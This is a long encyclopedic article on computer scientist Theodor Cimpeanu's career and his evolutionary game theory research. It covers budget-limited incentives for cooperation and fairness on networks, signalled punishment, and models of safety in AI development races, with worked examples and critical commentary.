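# Theodor Cimpeanu: career and research on incentives, AI races and cooperation

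## Career, collaborators and method

Theodor Cimpeanu is a computer scientist who uses mathematical models and simulations to study how cooperation, fairness and safe behaviour spread among self-interested agents. His field is evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population whose members tend to copy whatever earns more. Many of his papers add an outside institution with a limited budget, which can reward good behaviour or penalise bad, and work out how it should spend the money. He has also modelled companies racing to build artificial intelligence (AI), and the effect that software agents might have on the people who deal with them. (The mathematician Radu Cimpeanu is a different person.)

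The University of Stirling's *Biological and Environmental Sciences staff directory*, last updated on 9 April 2026, lists Cimpeanu as a postdoctoral research fellow. He is a computer scientist, while most of his colleagues there work in fields such as ecology and soil science, but the evolutionary game theory he works on came out of biology. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), John Maynard Smith and George R. Price introduced it in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* by combining classical game theory with Darwinian evolution. Economists, sociologists and anthropologists now use it too.

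### From Teesside to Stirling

Teesside University in Middlesbrough awarded Cimpeanu his doctorate on 1 October 2022. He wrote his thesis, *Cost Effective Interventions in Complex Networks using Agent-Based Modelling and Simulations*, under The Anh Han, Simon Lynch and Yifeng Zeng. The project was under way by May 2020, when he published a short paper with the same title for the doctoral consortium of the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems. The thesis covers, in order, rewards for cooperation, fairness, the threat of punishment and the regulation of AI. Much of his later work continues one of these lines of research.

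His next post was at the University of St Andrews, where he was working by January 2023, when he gave it as his address on a preprint, Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* The university's page *Dr Theodor Cimpeanu* gives his title as Research Fellow, and his papers list his affiliation as the School of Mathematics and Statistics. He worked with Alexander J. Stewart of the same school, and in December 2023 the two released Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, without Han, his co-author on almost everything else. The paper models people and artificial agents bargaining with one another.

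No exact date is public, but the affiliations on his papers suggest that Cimpeanu moved from St Andrews to Stirling between March 2024 and February 2025. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) still listed him at St Andrews in March 2024. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) listed him at Stirling in February 2025, with St Andrews in parentheses, which in that report marks where an author did most of the work. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) again listed him at St Andrews in March 2025, but that may be an old address on a project that had started earlier. From May 2025 the dated records agree on Stirling, beginning with the simulation code for *Evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025).

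The only grant on record that names him personally is John Templeton Foundation grant 62281. It is listed as support for "T.C." in the funding note to *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt in Structured Populations* (2023), a conference abstract he wrote with Luís Moniz Pereira and Han. Stirling's record of the 2023 paper with Santos and Han lists the University of St Andrews as funder.

The acknowledgements of his 2025 work list several further awards, including one from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), two from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and a small grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, for a workshop that Han organised. These do not count as Cimpeanu's own awards, because none names him as the holder and most cover a project or a whole group of authors. The UKRI award comes from a pilot scheme for interdisciplinary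 research. UKRI's *Awarded projects from round 1 of the Cross research council responsive mode* (2025) describes one Stirling project in that scheme, which combines video games with ecological and social models. Two of the project's leaders work in Cimpeanu's department, so it may be connected with his post, but the booklet does not mention him.

### The people he writes with

Han, of Teesside's School of Computing, Engineering and Digital Technologies, supervised Cimpeanu and has been a co-author at every stage since. In 2020 Han, Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist at the Université libre de Bruxelles, published a model of an idealised AI race. Two years later Cimpeanu joined the four to extend the model to populations in which some developers have far more connections than others.

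Santos works at INESC-ID, a research institute in Lisbon, and at the Instituto Superior Técnico. In papers from 2005 and 2006, he and Jorge Pacheco, joined by Lenaerts on the second, found that cooperation does much better when a few individuals have very many contacts. These papers are a large part of the reason researchers in this field care about networks. Cimpeanu's work on institutional incentives (rewards or penalties that an outside body pays for to change behaviour) starts from that result. A different Santos, Fernando P. Santos of the University of Amsterdam, co-authored the papers about media and AI.

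Pereira is a computer scientist at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa who works on machine ethics. He, Han and others published a model of guilt in 2017. Cimpeanu helped extend it to networks, in work that ended with Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*. Cedric Perret, who has also written with Han on when to trust intelligent machines, co-authored the first fairness paper in 2021. Alessandro Di Stefano, of Han's school at Teesside, joined the group for the second in 2023. Stewart came to the subject from the theory of repeated games, where he and Joshua Plotkin had studied how extortion and generosity evolve.

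Cimpeanu's main collaborators at Stirling are Simon Powers and Marcus Krellner. Powers models institutions and trust. He works in the Division of Computing Science and Mathematics, a different part of the university from Cimpeanu's, and was still at Edinburgh Napier University in March 2024. Krellner studies reputation and made the same moves as Cimpeanu. He was at St Andrews in 2024 and in Biological and Environmental Sciences at Stirling by September 2025, when *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) appeared. The April 2026 staff directory no longer lists Krellner.

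Cimpeanu is first author of the incentives, fairness and guilt papers. The papers on AI governance come from a group of eleven to eighteen people gathered around Han. Two of these papers list their authors alphabetically, so his position in them does not show how much he contributed. The report by Hammond and colleagues groups its 44 authors by size of contribution and lists him among the minor contributors.

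### Two games

Each of these models starts from a game, a rule that sets what every player earns for each combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward, R; if both defect, each earns the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation, T, and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

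Cimpeanu's papers use two special cases of the prisoner's dilemma. One is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. The other is a scaled-down "weak" version, in which b alone sets the temptation to defect.

| A player's payoff when | Symbol | Donation game | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defecting against a cooperator | T | b | 3 | b, above 1 and up to 2 |
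| both cooperate | R | b − c | 2 | 1 |
| both defect | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cooperating against a defector | S | −c | −1 | 0 |

In the numerical column, a player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of -1 if the other player defects. Defecting is better by 1 either way, but if both players defect, each gets 0, whereas each would get 2 if both cooperated. When the same pair plays many rounds, the models also require that 2R exceed T + S, which ensures that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

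The weak version is easier on cooperators, because a cooperator facing a defector gets 0, the same as it would get by defecting. Cimpeanu and colleagues used it in their incentives paper to compare their results with earlier work on lattices, although they knew that cooperation already does well under it on scale-free networks. This choice affects how to interpret their results, because a reward can increase cooperation less where many agents already cooperate without one.

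The ultimatum game is about fairness. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share p of a sum. If the responder accepts, the responder gets p and the proposer keeps 1 − p; otherwise, both get nothing. Since chance decides who proposes, a strategy needs two numbers, the offer p an agent makes and the smallest offer q it will accept. Suppose Anna offers 0.4 and accepts no less than 0.3, while Ben offers 0.2 and accepts 0.1 or more. When Anna proposes, Ben accepts, so she gets 0.6 and he gets 0.4. When Ben proposes, Anna refuses his 0.2 and both get nothing.

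Over the two games Anna has earned more than Ben, but responders generally lose money by refusing offers. Those who accept lower offers lose fewer deals, and once low thresholds are common, proposers gain by offering less. Cimpeanu and Stewart describe the usual end point of social learning in this game as p = q = 0, the least fair outcome possible. People in laboratory experiments are much fairer. One explanation from earlier work is that people know something about which offers their partners have accepted before, and models that include this information move towards fairer splits.

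### How agents copy each other

Agents in these models do not calculate their best move. They look at someone else's earnings and may switch to that person's strategy, a process that the field calls social learning. In most of Cimpeanu's papers the chance of switching follows the Fermi function, a formula from physics:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here p is the probability that an agent copies another (not the offer in the ultimatum game), d is the other agent's payoff minus the agent's own, and β is the intensity of selection, which sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. At β = 0, p is one half whatever the payoffs. When β is large, agents almost always copy someone with a higher payoff and almost never someone with a lower one.

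For example, in the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.8, Anna cooperates and scores 3 because three of her four neighbours also cooperate. The fourth, Ben, defects. Two of his neighbours cooperate, so he scores 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, and d, Ben's score minus Anna's, is 0.6. Anna copies Ben with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−6)), or 99.8%, when β = 10, but only 65% when β = 1. If an institution pays Anna a bonus of 1 for cooperating, her score rises to 4 and d becomes −0.4. The chance that she switches to defecting then falls from 99.8% to 1.8% at β = 10, but only from 65% to 40% at β = 1.

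So it matters where the value of β comes from. The incentives paper uses a noise term K, equal to 1/β, and sets it at 0.1, which gives the β = 10 of the example. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), an earlier version of their guilt paper, sets β at 1. Both papers justify the choice by citing the same three earlier works, including experiments with human subjects. The tenfold gap suggests that the number is closer to a convention than to a measurement of how people imitate, although it is less of a contradiction than it looks because the two games have different payoff scales. Cimpeanu and Stewart use values as high as 2,000 in their main simulations, which compare average payoffs that differ very little. At β = 2,000, a difference of 0.001 gives an 88% chance of copying.

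Some runs replace the formula with a deterministic rule, under which every agent copies its highest-scoring neighbour. Many models also let an agent occasionally try a strategy at random, which is called mutation. Without mutation, once all agents use the same strategy, the population can't change, because there is no other strategy to copy.

### Who meets whom, and why the models need simulation

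In a well-mixed population, everyone can interact with everyone else. This is the easiest case to analyze mathematically, because all that matters is how many agents use each strategy. For very large populations, researchers use the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. In smaller populations, if mutation is rare enough, there is nearly always only one strategy present, and at most two. Researchers can then simplify the analysis by treating the population as jumping between states in which everyone uses the same strategy, and calculate how much time it spends in each.

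People mostly interact with a limited set of others. The simplest way to represent this is a square lattice, a grid on which every agent has the same small number of neighbours, typically four. Cooperators on a lattice can form blocks and benefit from interacting with one another, while only those at the edge of the block interact with defectors. Scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few, are closer than lattices to a social network or the web.

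Cimpeanu and colleagues build two kinds of scale-free network for the incentives paper, both averaging four links per agent to match the lattice. The Barabási–Albert model links each newcomer to two existing agents, favouring those who already have many links. It produces large hubs but little clustering, meaning that two neighbours of the same agent are seldom linked to each other. The Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin model attaches each newcomer to both ends of an existing link, which forms a triangle each time and makes clustering high.

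Hubs matter because an agent's score in that paper is the sum over all its neighbours. A cooperating hub with 30 cooperating neighbours scores 30, while a defector with two links can score at most 3.6, so a defector who compares itself with the hub will almost certainly switch to cooperation. A defecting hub in the same position scores 54 at first, but its neighbours then copy it, and once they defect it gains nothing from them. This is roughly why inequality of connections can protect cooperation before any institution spends money, and also why a badly placed reward can have odd effects.

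On a network, the arrangement of strategies matters as well as their number. A well-mixed population of 2,000 agents with two strategies has 2,001 possible states, one for each number of cooperators. On a network, the same population has 2 to the power of 2,000 possible arrangements, a number with 603 digits, because each agent can use either strategy. General formulas for irregular networks can't be derived except in special cases, so Cimpeanu simulates them agent by agent. The published code for the guilt paper does this in the programming language Julia, using the Agents.jl package.

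In the incentives paper, every agent starts a run as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. In each generation, agents play the prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours and add up their scores, the institution pays any cooperators who meet its conditions, and the agents then update their strategies. Runs under the deterministic rule use networks of 5,000 agents and last 75 generations. Under the Fermi rule, where the population settles more slowly, the networks have 2,000 agents and runs last 500 generations. In both cases, the authors average results over the last 25 generations. Since a single network or random start could skew the results, they generate ten networks of each kind and run every setting 30 times on each.

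Repeated simulation runs account for chance, but they cannot show whether the copying rule is right, and the rule affects the results. When Cimpeanu and colleagues switched from the deterministic rule to the Fermi rule, cooperation without any incentive rose on the highly clustered networks and fell on the others. This reversed which kind of network had more to gain from investment. Simulations and equations can also give different results. In the 2025 model of media and AI safety, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that a population can get stuck in universal defection under the replicator equation, whereas simulated agents, who sometimes experiment at random, escaped it.

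## Paying for cooperation and fairness on a limited budget

An institution can encourage cooperation by paying people who cooperate, but it can rarely afford to pay everyone all the time. In his thesis, Cimpeanu asks how to get the most cooperation for the least money when some people have far more connections than others.

Han and his colleagues had already studied the problem in populations without such differences. For a well-mixed population there is a formula, which Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) set out in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*. To hold cooperation at a long-run share ω, the institution must add at least this much to each cooperator's payoff:

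θ = d + ln(ω / (1 − ω)) / ((N − 1) × β)

Here θ is the payment, d is how much more a defector earns than a cooperator, N is the population size and β is the intensity of selection. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, N = 100 and β = 1, d is 1.03. A payment of about 1.05 then gives 90% cooperation, and about 1.08 gives 99%. A larger payment never reduces cooperation. On a square lattice, Han, Lynch and others found in 2018 that the institution did best by supporting cooperators with exactly one defecting neighbour.

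Neither setting has hubs. In *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments*, Chen and Perc (2014) asked how to divide a limited sum between well-connected and poorly connected agents on a scale-free network. They found that hubs should get more when cooperation is very productive. They aimed to get the most from a given sum, whereas Cimpeanu looked for the cheapest way to reach a given level of cooperation.

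### How the institution chooses whom to pay

Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019), in *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, set up the scheme reused in the later reward papers. After each round of games, the institution adds a fixed amount θ to the score of each cooperator that meets a given rule. Agents copy each other only after these rewards are added, so a rewarded cooperator is less likely to switch strategies and more likely to be copied.

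The rules differ in what the institution observes:

- Under the population-based rule, it pays every cooperator, but only while cooperators make up no more than a set share of the population. With a threshold of 0.5, payments stop once more than half cooperate. With a threshold of 1, they never stop.
- Under the neighbourhood-based rule, it pays a cooperator if the share of that agent's neighbours who cooperate is at or below the threshold. A low threshold reaches only cooperators surrounded by defectors.
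- Under the influence-based rule, it pays cooperators with enough links. Here a high threshold is the strict one, because only hubs meet it.

The total cost is the number of payments made during a run multiplied by θ, the size of each payment. If 3,000 cooperators qualify for a payment of 2, that generation costs 6,000. The models have no budget cap. Cimpeanu and his co-authors compare the totals afterwards and set aside schemes that no institution could afford. They also treat information as free, which makes the neighbourhood-based rule look better than it should, since it requires knowing what everyone's neighbours are doing. Agents in the models also don't change their behaviour to qualify for payments, as Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper.

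### Why a reward can backfire

The 2019 simulations used 5,000 agents and the deterministic copying rule, with b set at 1.8. On Barabási–Albert networks, which have little clustering, cooperation was common without any payment, and many medium-sized payments reduced it. When the institution paid 5 to every cooperator whenever cooperation was at or below 80%, cooperation rose and fell in cycles in some populations. Under this copying rule, payments helped if they were either very small or very large, with a threshold high enough that they continued even when most agents already cooperated.

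A made-up network of ten agents shows how a payment can do harm. Cara's only neighbour is Dan, who is also linked to two identical branches. Each branch is a line of four agents, Max, Eve, Gina and Hal, with Max next to Dan. At the start, Dan and both Maxes defect and everyone else cooperates. Each agent copies its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour scored higher than it did.

Without payments, Cara scores 0 and Dan scores 1.8, so Cara switches to defection. Nobody else changes. Max earns 1.8 by exploiting Eve, but Eve's other neighbour, Gina, scores 2, so Eve keeps cooperating. Six of the ten agents cooperate from then on, at no cost.

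Now suppose the institution pays 2 to any cooperator who has no cooperating neighbour. Cara scores 2 and keeps cooperating, and Dan copies her. But each Max can now exploit Dan as well as Eve, and scores 3.6. That is more than Gina's 2, so both Eves switch to defection along with Dan. Gina has lost a cooperating neighbour and defects one generation later.

| Generation | Cara | Dan | Max (two) | Eve (two) | Gina (two) | Hal (two) | Cooperators | Paid |
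|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | D | C | C | C | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | C | C | D | C | C | C | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | D | D | C | C | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | C | C | D | D | D | C | 4 | 4 |

Generation 5 is the same as generation 3, so the last two rows repeat forever. The institution spends 6 every two generations and gets four or five cooperators, when it could have had six without paying anything. Paying 2 to all seven cooperators at the start would have cost 14 and converted everyone at once. In the simulations, too, paying nearly every cooperator could work where paying fewer did damage.

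Clustering changes the outcome. Add a link between Eve and Hal in each branch, so that Eve, Gina and Hal form a triangle. Eve now scores 2 in the first generation, which beats Max's 1.8, so Max copies her while Dan copies Cara. A single payment of 2 has made all ten agents cooperate. (The new link also gives Eve and Hal an extra partner, which helps them. The simulated networks avoid this complication by keeping the average at four links whether clustering is high or low.)

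The 2019 simulations gave similar results on the highly clustered Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin networks. Without payments, defectors often took over quickly if they started in the oldest and best-connected positions. Under the population-based rule, even a minimal payment at any point while cooperation was declining led to full cooperation, and continuing to pay once more than half the agents cooperated mostly just raised the total cost. Cimpeanu plotted the costs of this rule in his 2020 doctoral consortium paper, with axes that run to about 300,000 for the clustered networks and 4 million for the others.

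Paying hubs did little on the networks with low clustering, because most hubs there already cooperated and the remaining defectors were among poorly connected agents whom the hubs could not influence. The neighbourhood-based rule had the widest range of harmful settings but was also the most able to reach full cooperation. Excluding the least connected agents from it removed almost all the risk but also reduced the gains.

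The apparent damage depends partly on when the simulation ends. The runs stopped after 75 generations, and the 2019 paper notes that many of the cycles would have settled into full cooperation after about 250. By then the institution would have spent far too much, so the warning about cost still holds. But Cimpeanu's thesis abstract says that reckless payments can lead to "the collapse of cooperation", which is a strong description of these results, given that the scale for cooperation on networks with low clustering starts at 75% in the 2020 plot.

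The authors expected that more random copying would reduce or even eliminate the cycles. When they tested this in the 2023 paper, using the Fermi rule, the opposite happened. Payments that were too small now reduced cooperation on highly clustered networks too, and the neighbourhood-based rule was again the most likely to do harm. However, for any target level of cooperation, the best scheme was still at least ten times cheaper on the clustered networks.

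*Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* finds that it does not, and the finding holds for two copying rules and two kinds of network. It has not been shown to hold much more widely, because all the reported results use b = 1.8 and the incentive papers use only generated networks, although Cimpeanu planned in 2020 to analyse real ones such as Facebook or Twitter.

### Fairness: paying proposers, responders or both

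In the ultimatum game every agent sometimes proposes and sometimes responds, so the institution must also decide which role to reward. Cimpeanu, Perret and Han (2021), in *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?*, simplified the game so that agents make either a high or a low offer, and either insist on a high offer or accept a low one. This gives four strategies:

| Strategy | Offer | Lowest offer accepted |
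|---|---|---|
| HH | high | high |
| HL | high | low |
| LH | low | high |
| LL | low | low |

The institution could pay everyone who makes high offers (HH and HL), everyone who insists on them (HH and LH), or only those who do both (HH). The authors measured success by the share of agents making high offers, regardless of which offers those agents would accept.

When agents were on a square lattice and the institution observed only population totals, paying HH alone was always cheapest. The cost depended heavily on the mutation rate. At a rate of 0.0001, the institution could get 75% of agents to make fair offers for 530, and 99% for 999. At a rate of 0.01, reaching 99% cost 487,514, because random switching kept producing unfair agents and the institution had to keep paying. At a rate of 0.2, no scheme reached 90%.

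The payoffs suggest why it helps to be strict about which agents to pay. If a high offer is 0.6 and a low one 0.1, as in the group's next fairness paper, an LL agent averages 0.75 per game against an HL agent, which accepts its low offers, but only 0.3 against an HH agent, which refuses them. Paying HL agents therefore supports the agents that unfair proposers exploit most easily.

*Cost-efficient interventions for promoting fairness in the ultimatum game* (2021), a longer journal paper from the same year, also covers payments based on neighbourhoods. According to the group's later summary, targeting HH was again best in almost all cases, and looser targets were worthwhile only when mutation was high.

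That changed when the group moved to scale-free networks. Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues (2022), in *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness*, which a journal published in 2023, ran 2,000 agents for 500,000 generations under the Fermi rule. They used two measures of influence. One counts an agent's links. The other, eigenvector centrality, gives more weight to links with agents who are themselves well connected. These are the lowest total costs they found for getting 75% or 99% of agents to make fair offers:

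| What the institution observes | Low clustering, 75% | Low clustering, 99% | High clustering, 75% | High clustering, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 168,655 | 293,956 | 294,102 | 342,927 |
| Each neighbourhood | 112,870 | 112,870 | 123,497 | 123,497 |
| Number of links | 66,891 | 512,727 | 25,173 | 1,260,950 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 66,252 | 705,906 | 14,995 | 4,026,960 |

An institution that needs only 75% of the population to be fair should pay hubs, the agents with the most connections. The cheapest scheme on the clustered networks considered only the top 0.1% of agents, or two out of 2,000. But hubs have too little influence at the edges of the network to convert the last unfair agents, and trying to do it through them becomes extremely expensive. The neighbourhood-based rule costs the same for a 75% target as for a 99% target, because its cheapest successful setting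 already makes at least 99% of the population fair. It is then hard for unfair agents to return, so the institution can stop paying.

The cheapest neighbourhood schemes paid both HH and LH agents. An LH agent makes stingy offers, but its refusals still hurt other stingy proposers. The authors attribute the result to the fact that several strategies can coexist in the same part of a diverse network, so a looser rule can still strengthen good behaviour. The institution does not have to check how an agent behaves in both roles, which supports the title's claim that diversity reduces complexity.

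The claim about cost is harder to judge. Every total in the table is far above the 530 that was enough on the lattice at the lowest mutation rate, although the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. The individual payments are also very large. The best neighbourhood scheme on networks with low clustering pays 56.23 at a time, while an agent with four fair neighbours earns 2 per generation. The paper does show that, within a scale-free network, an institution can save money by paying hubs and accepting some unfairness.

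Setting the fair offer at 0.6 is also odd, because people in experiments rarely offer more than half. The authors picked these values because they produced roughly the least fairness without payments, and they repeated the analysis with an offer of 0.5 to check the findings.

### Cooperating out of fear

Punishment could be cheaper than reward if the threat alone is enough. Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, studied this in a well-mixed population where agents punish each other without an institution. A punisher cooperates, then pays a cost p to take an amount q from anyone who defected against it. In earlier models, this works only when punishment is very efficient, meaning that q is several times p, because otherwise punishers lose too much themselves.

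Cimpeanu and Han added a punisher who gives up additional payoff to advertise each punishment, and a "fearful" defector who cooperates with punishers who have advertised and defects against everyone else, including punishers who have not yet punished anyone in that generation. The fearful defector is punished for this, but one punishment is enough to warn all the others about that punisher.

The main example uses T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, with p = 1, q = 3 and a signalling cost of 1. An ordinary defector who meets an advertising punisher gets −1, and the punisher gets −3. A fearful defector who has seen the signal cooperates, and both get 1. Fearful defectors therefore do better than ordinary ones and replace them. But fearful defectors get 0 from each other, while punishers get 1 from each other, so the punishers then take over.

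This depends on the fearful defectors. Against ordinary defectors alone, punishers do as well as defectors when they make up half the population without signalling, or three fifths with it. The paper's own payoffs imply that the higher threshold is a disadvantage for signallers, although the paper interprets it as a small advantage. When signallers make up half the population, for example, they average −1 and the defectors −0.5. Signallers decline whenever their share is below three fifths, so signalling makes it harder for them to become established.

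To check the equations, the authors simulated 100 agents for 10,000 generations and averaged 500 runs for each setting. When signalling was almost free, cooperation reached about 70% once q was more than 1.5 times p. Ordinary punishment was effective only when q was more than 3 times p. Even when punishing cost more than the damage it did, agents cooperated almost half the time.

The difference in average payoff was larger still. Each agent plays 99 others, so it would earn 99 if everyone cooperated and 0 if everyone defected. With highly efficient punishment, the average was about −25 without signals and about 75 with them. Punishment without signals had produced cooperation but left agents worse off than if they had all defected, because punishers and defectors kept hurting each other. When signalling was costly, average payoffs also fell even as cooperation rose.

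This gap between cooperation and welfare later became a research topic. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) counts the institution's spending as a loss and finds that rewards leave society better off under a much wider range of conditions than punishments do. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best payment for welfare can differ considerably from the cheapest one or the one that produces the most cooperation. *Cooperation versus social welfare* (2026), a review by Han, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, argues that interventions should aim at welfare first. By that standard, the cost tables in the reward papers are incomplete, because they don't report what the population gained.

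The threat model also assumes that fearful defectors always notice and believe a signal, and that no agent can advertise a punishment it did not carry out. Cimpeanu and Han suggested studying defectors who judge which threats to take seriously, and testing the model on networks. They also wanted to know whether signalling could make an institution's incentives cheaper. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) addresses a similar question, but without signalling. In that model, paying ordinary cooperators achieved no more than doing nothing, while paying cooperators who punish defectors worked better than paying those who reward other cooperators.

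## Safety in AI races and trust in AI regulation

In the incentive papers, the institution always knows which behaviour to encourage. In a race to develop AI, the right behaviour is less clear, because safety checks take time and money, and whether they are worth it depends on how dangerous the technology is. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a game to find out when developers would make the wrong choice without regulation. Cimpeanu's work on AI safety starts from this game.

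### The race game

Two developers race to dominate a field of AI. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and pays a cost c in each round for safety checks. An unsafe developer skips the checks and works s times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize B, or they split it if they finish together. In every round they also share an income b from the products they already sell, in proportion to their speed.

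Skipping safety carries two risks. In each round there is a probability f that an unsafe developer gets caught and earns nothing from its products. There is also a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. These are the average payoffs per round, with an example that uses the values c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, W = 100, f = 0.5 and r = 0.5:

| Developer and rival | Payoff per round | Example |
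|---|---|---|
| safe against safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| safe against unsafe | (1 − f) × b/(s + 1) + f × b − c | 1.8 |
| unsafe against safe | (1 − r) × (sB/W + (1 − f) × sb/(s + 1)) | 75.6 |
| unsafe against unsafe | (1 − r) × (sB/2W + (1 − f²) × b/2) | 38.25 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But two developers earn 38.25 each if both are unsafe, compared with 51 each if both are safe, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

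Whether there is a dilemma depends on r. In a short race like this one, the prize is so large that the other terms hardly matter. Two safe developers then get about B/2W each, and two unsafe ones get about (1 − r) × sB/2W each, so both do better if both are safe when r is above 1 − 1/s.

Safety spreads under a stricter condition. A lone safe developer must be more likely to take over an unsafe population than a lone unsafe developer is to take over a safe one. In a large population, this happens when the safe strategy's total earnings against both kinds of rival exceed the unsafe strategy's. The safe total is about B/2W, because a safe developer never wins the prize against an unsafe one. The unsafe total is 3(1 − r)sB/2W. Safety therefore spreads only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

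For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers do better on average by taking the risk. Above 0.78, the danger alone makes them careful. Between the two, they would all gain from being safe but tend towards unsafe work, so Han and colleagues see a case for regulation in this range. When they added a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move, the thresholds did not change. With more than two developers in each race, the range that needs regulation grew, and the range in which developers chose safety by themselves disappeared.

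In a long race, developers can instead take too few risks. If W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and income from products matters more. With f = 0.6 and r = 0.1, two unsafe developers average about 1.16 each per round, while two safe ones average about 1. Yet safe development spreads, because each time an unsafe developer gets caught, its safe rival takes the whole market. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

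That advice depends on the paper's measure of welfare, which is the developers' average payoff. In one version of the model, a disaster also hurts the other developers in the race, and the thresholds for short races stay the same. But the average leaves out harm to users or the public, so a level of risk that suits the developers could be far too high for everyone else.

### Races on networks

In the original game, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when some developers compete with many more rivals than others. Cimpeanu, the first of five authors, wrote the simulation software and prepared the figures. *Scientific Reports* published the paper in February 2022, and Teesside University lists it as a product of an AI race project that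 the Future of Life Institute funded from 2018 to 2021.

Each developer in the model runs a separate two-player race against each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Its strategy is either always safe or always unsafe, until it copies a neighbour's strategy under the Fermi rule. The simulations compared a well-mixed population of 100, a square lattice of 1,024, and scale-free networks of 1,000 with low or high clustering. For the scale-free networks, they included 25 runs of each setting on each of ten low-clustering and ten high-clustering networks.

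Placing developers on a lattice made almost no difference, even when each had eight neighbours instead of four. On scale-free networks, unsafe work fell in nearly all short-race settings, and it fell further when clustering was high. The range of risk levels that required regulation shrank but did not disappear, and unsafe work fell little near the bottom of that range. In long races, scale-free networks increased risk-taking where it benefited developers, but occasionally also where safety would have been better for them.

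As in the prisoner's dilemma, hubs explain much of this. Using the payoffs from the table, suppose a safe hub has 29 safe neighbours and one unsafe one. The hub scores 29 × 51 + 1.8, or about 1,481. If the unsafe neighbour has two links, both to safe developers, it scores 2 × 75.6, or about 151. The neighbour earns more per race than the hub, but it will almost certainly copy the hub because the hub's total is so much higher. An unsafe hub, like a defecting hub in the prisoner's dilemma, lowers its own score once its neighbours copy it.

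Dividing each score by the number of neighbours gives the safe hub 49 and its unsafe neighbour 76, so the hub is now the one likely to switch. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made this change in the simulations, scale-free networks behaved much like the well-mixed population. The benefit therefore depends on hubs earning more because they run more races. This may hold for a company that sells one system in many markets, but not for one that has to divide its staff and computing power among them.

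### Should regulators target the hubs?

The next simulations made some developers permanently safe ("safety zealots"), starting with the best connected. In a short race with r = 0.5, converting the hubs cut unsafe work sharply, especially on highly clustered networks. Converting developers with a medium number of links added less, and the effect soon levelled off. With r = 0.1, where developers gain from taking risks, converting hubs reduced risk-taking only gradually. In long races, a single zealot at the largest hub (0.1% of the population) was enough to make everyone safe in most runs, even in cases where the developers would have been better off taking risks.

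The paper concludes from this that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected developers, and that doing so would ease the race "in nearly all cases". Its supplement is more cautious. It reports that giving the zealots extra speed or an enormous extra payoff helped only slightly, and that targeting a very small minority does not remove the problem entirely.

The simulations also leave out the hardest part of the policy, which is winning over the hubs. Zealots stay safe however much they lose, so the model assumes the regulator has already succeeded. It also omits enforcement costs and doesn't let developers hide unsafe work or move abroad. In the earlier reward papers, careless payments could reduce cooperation, so how a regulator wins over a hub could matter as much as which hub it chooses.

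The model includes no real firms either. Cimpeanu and his co-authors cite research on business alliances and scientific co-authorship to argue that real networks are very unequal, but they generate their own networks and acknowledge that they do not know the true one. They also assume that developers copy the same firms they compete with. A population of 1,000 developers is also a poor match for the most advanced AI, which only a few companies can afford to build.

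Even with a good map of the industry, a regulator would need to know r and the length of the race, because the right policy can reverse when either changes. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, acknowledges that the data needed to estimate risk are usually missing early in a technology's development. To get around this, he prefers to let companies choose whether to make binding safety commitments and to penalise only those that break them.

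I think the targeting result is a good reason to find out which firms others compete with and imitate, but it is too weak to justify lighter rules for everyone else. The paper's suggestion of deliberately making the network more unequal has even weaker support, because the benefit of inequality mostly disappears when scores are divided by the number of neighbours.

### Giving regulators a reason to regulate

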